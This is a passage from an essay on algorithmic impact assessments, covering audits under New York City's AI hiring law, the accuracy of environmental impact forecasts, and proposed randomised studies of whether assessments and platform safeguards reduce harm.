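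Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, breach the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Selective publication could easily produce this difference. For example, if 600 of 1,000 tools pass and 400 fail, and employers publish 10% of the good results and 1% of the bad ones, the public sees 60 passes and 4 failures, a pass rate of 94% instead of 60%.

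For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. They also found that missing data could hide a breach. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 50 are women, the true ratio is 0.73.

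Even complete audits would be a poor way to find feedback loops. They compare groups' results at one stage of hiring, and auditors need not check whether applicants have started tailoring their applications to the tool or whether its developer retrains it on the people it selected. A loop might show up as a ratio that worsens from year to year, but Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets auditors leave out particular periods if they disclose the choice.

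Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review, published in December 2025. City staff had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same ones and found at least 17 possible problems. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that it will enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively.

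New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that avoided the tools even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants is unknown, because no law requires employers to publish data on the biases of the people who read applications instead.

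### Fifty years of environmental forecasts

Environmental impact statements are a useful comparison because researchers have checked their forecasts against what happened. Paul Culhane's *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987) examined 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third could be called close to the actual result without qualification. Many were too vague to test properly. A forecast that a road will have "some effect" on wildlife, for example, is almost impossible to refute.

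In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley scored numerical predictions by how close the actual effect came to the predicted one. Their average accuracy was 44%. It was 53% where the effect was no worse than predicted, but 33% where the effect was worse and people most needed a warning.

A forecast can be useful even when it turns out to be inaccurate, because people may act on it to prevent the harm. If an impact statement predicts that warm water from a power station will kill fish and the developer then moves the outlet, the fish survive and the forecast looks wrong. The same happens when a hospital patient is predicted to fall ill but stays well because of extra help. But prevention cannot explain the effects that turned out worse than predicted.

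Researchers could check these forecasts only where someone had measured the effects after construction, and often nobody had. Follow-up monitoring also lets authorities control the effects. For example, an authority that measures dust around a mine every week can order the operator to reduce it, even if the forecast was wrong.

Adaptive algorithms should be harder to forecast than dust from a mine, because they can change in response to safeguards. But they should be much easier to monitor, because a platform already records what its users watch. This makes the cost of measurement a weaker excuse for a platform than for a mine.

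### What a duty can do without foresight

Defenders of assessment can accept this record and still support the duty to assess, because an assessment records what a company knew and when, names someone who has to act on it, and gives a regulator something to enforce. Their best example is TikTok Lite. In the later cases, the Commission used TikTok's own risk reports and internal documents as evidence against it. If TikTok had not recorded some of the risks, it could more easily have argued that nobody foresaw them.

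A company that expects a regulator or a court to use its assessment against it has a reason to look less closely for problems or record less of what it finds. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers may have withheld unfavourable audits because publishing them could invite discrimination lawsuits. A legislature could weaken this incentive by giving companies some protection for problems they report and promptly fix, and by penalising a missing assessment more heavily than an unfavourable one.

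Defenders also argue that prevented harms are hard to observe. A manager who expects to write an assessment may drop a risky feature before anyone outside the company hears of it. The employers who gave up hiring tools show that a legal duty can have this effect. The lack of visible successes is therefore weak evidence against assessments. But defenders could make the same argument if assessments prevented nothing, so it doesn't show that they work.

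### Comparisons that could show an effect

The most direct study would randomly assign some new systems to a full assessment and others to the usual review, then count serious harms in both groups. If 10% of systems cause serious harm after the usual review and a full assessment cuts that to 5%, the study would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few governments have that many comparable systems. A large platform might have enough if it randomised feature changes instead of whole products, although interference between features would complicate the count.

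A government that is phasing in mandatory assessments could randomise the order in which agencies have to start them. Independent researchers would have to choose the measures of harm beforehand and collect the data from every agency, including those not yet required to do assessments. Otherwise, agencies that do assessments might report more harm only because they had started looking for it.

Canada's scoring system allows another comparison like the one at the school districts' cutoff described earlier. If systems that score just below the cutoff for Level III later attract more complaints or reversed decisions than those just above it, the stricter requirements at Level III may be working. But officials can see the cutoff when they fill in the questionnaire. If many more systems score just below it than just above, some departments have probably adjusted their answers, and the two groups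 are no longer comparable. The imbalance would still be evidence of how departments complete the assessments.

To test only how well assessors predict, companies could register numerical forecasts before release and have outsiders check them later, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. For example, an assessor might forecast that between 1% and 1.5% of teenagers will have feeds dominated by dieting videos after three months. To be fair, the test should again compare the forecast with the assumption that the current rate will continue. If assessors' forecasts are no more accurate than that assumption, their work is useful only for the safeguards and duties it creates.

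Testing those safeguards requires withholding them from some users, at least for a while. According to a Bloomberg report described by Martin, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users, as a control group. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can tell from a single death whether the changes would have prevented it, but comparing the two groups could show whether they reduced exposure. A platform can get much of the same evidence by giving a safeguard first to the users most at risk, who are left out of the comparison, and then to everyone else in random order over a few weeks. An independent monitor can end the wait as soon as early results show a benefit.
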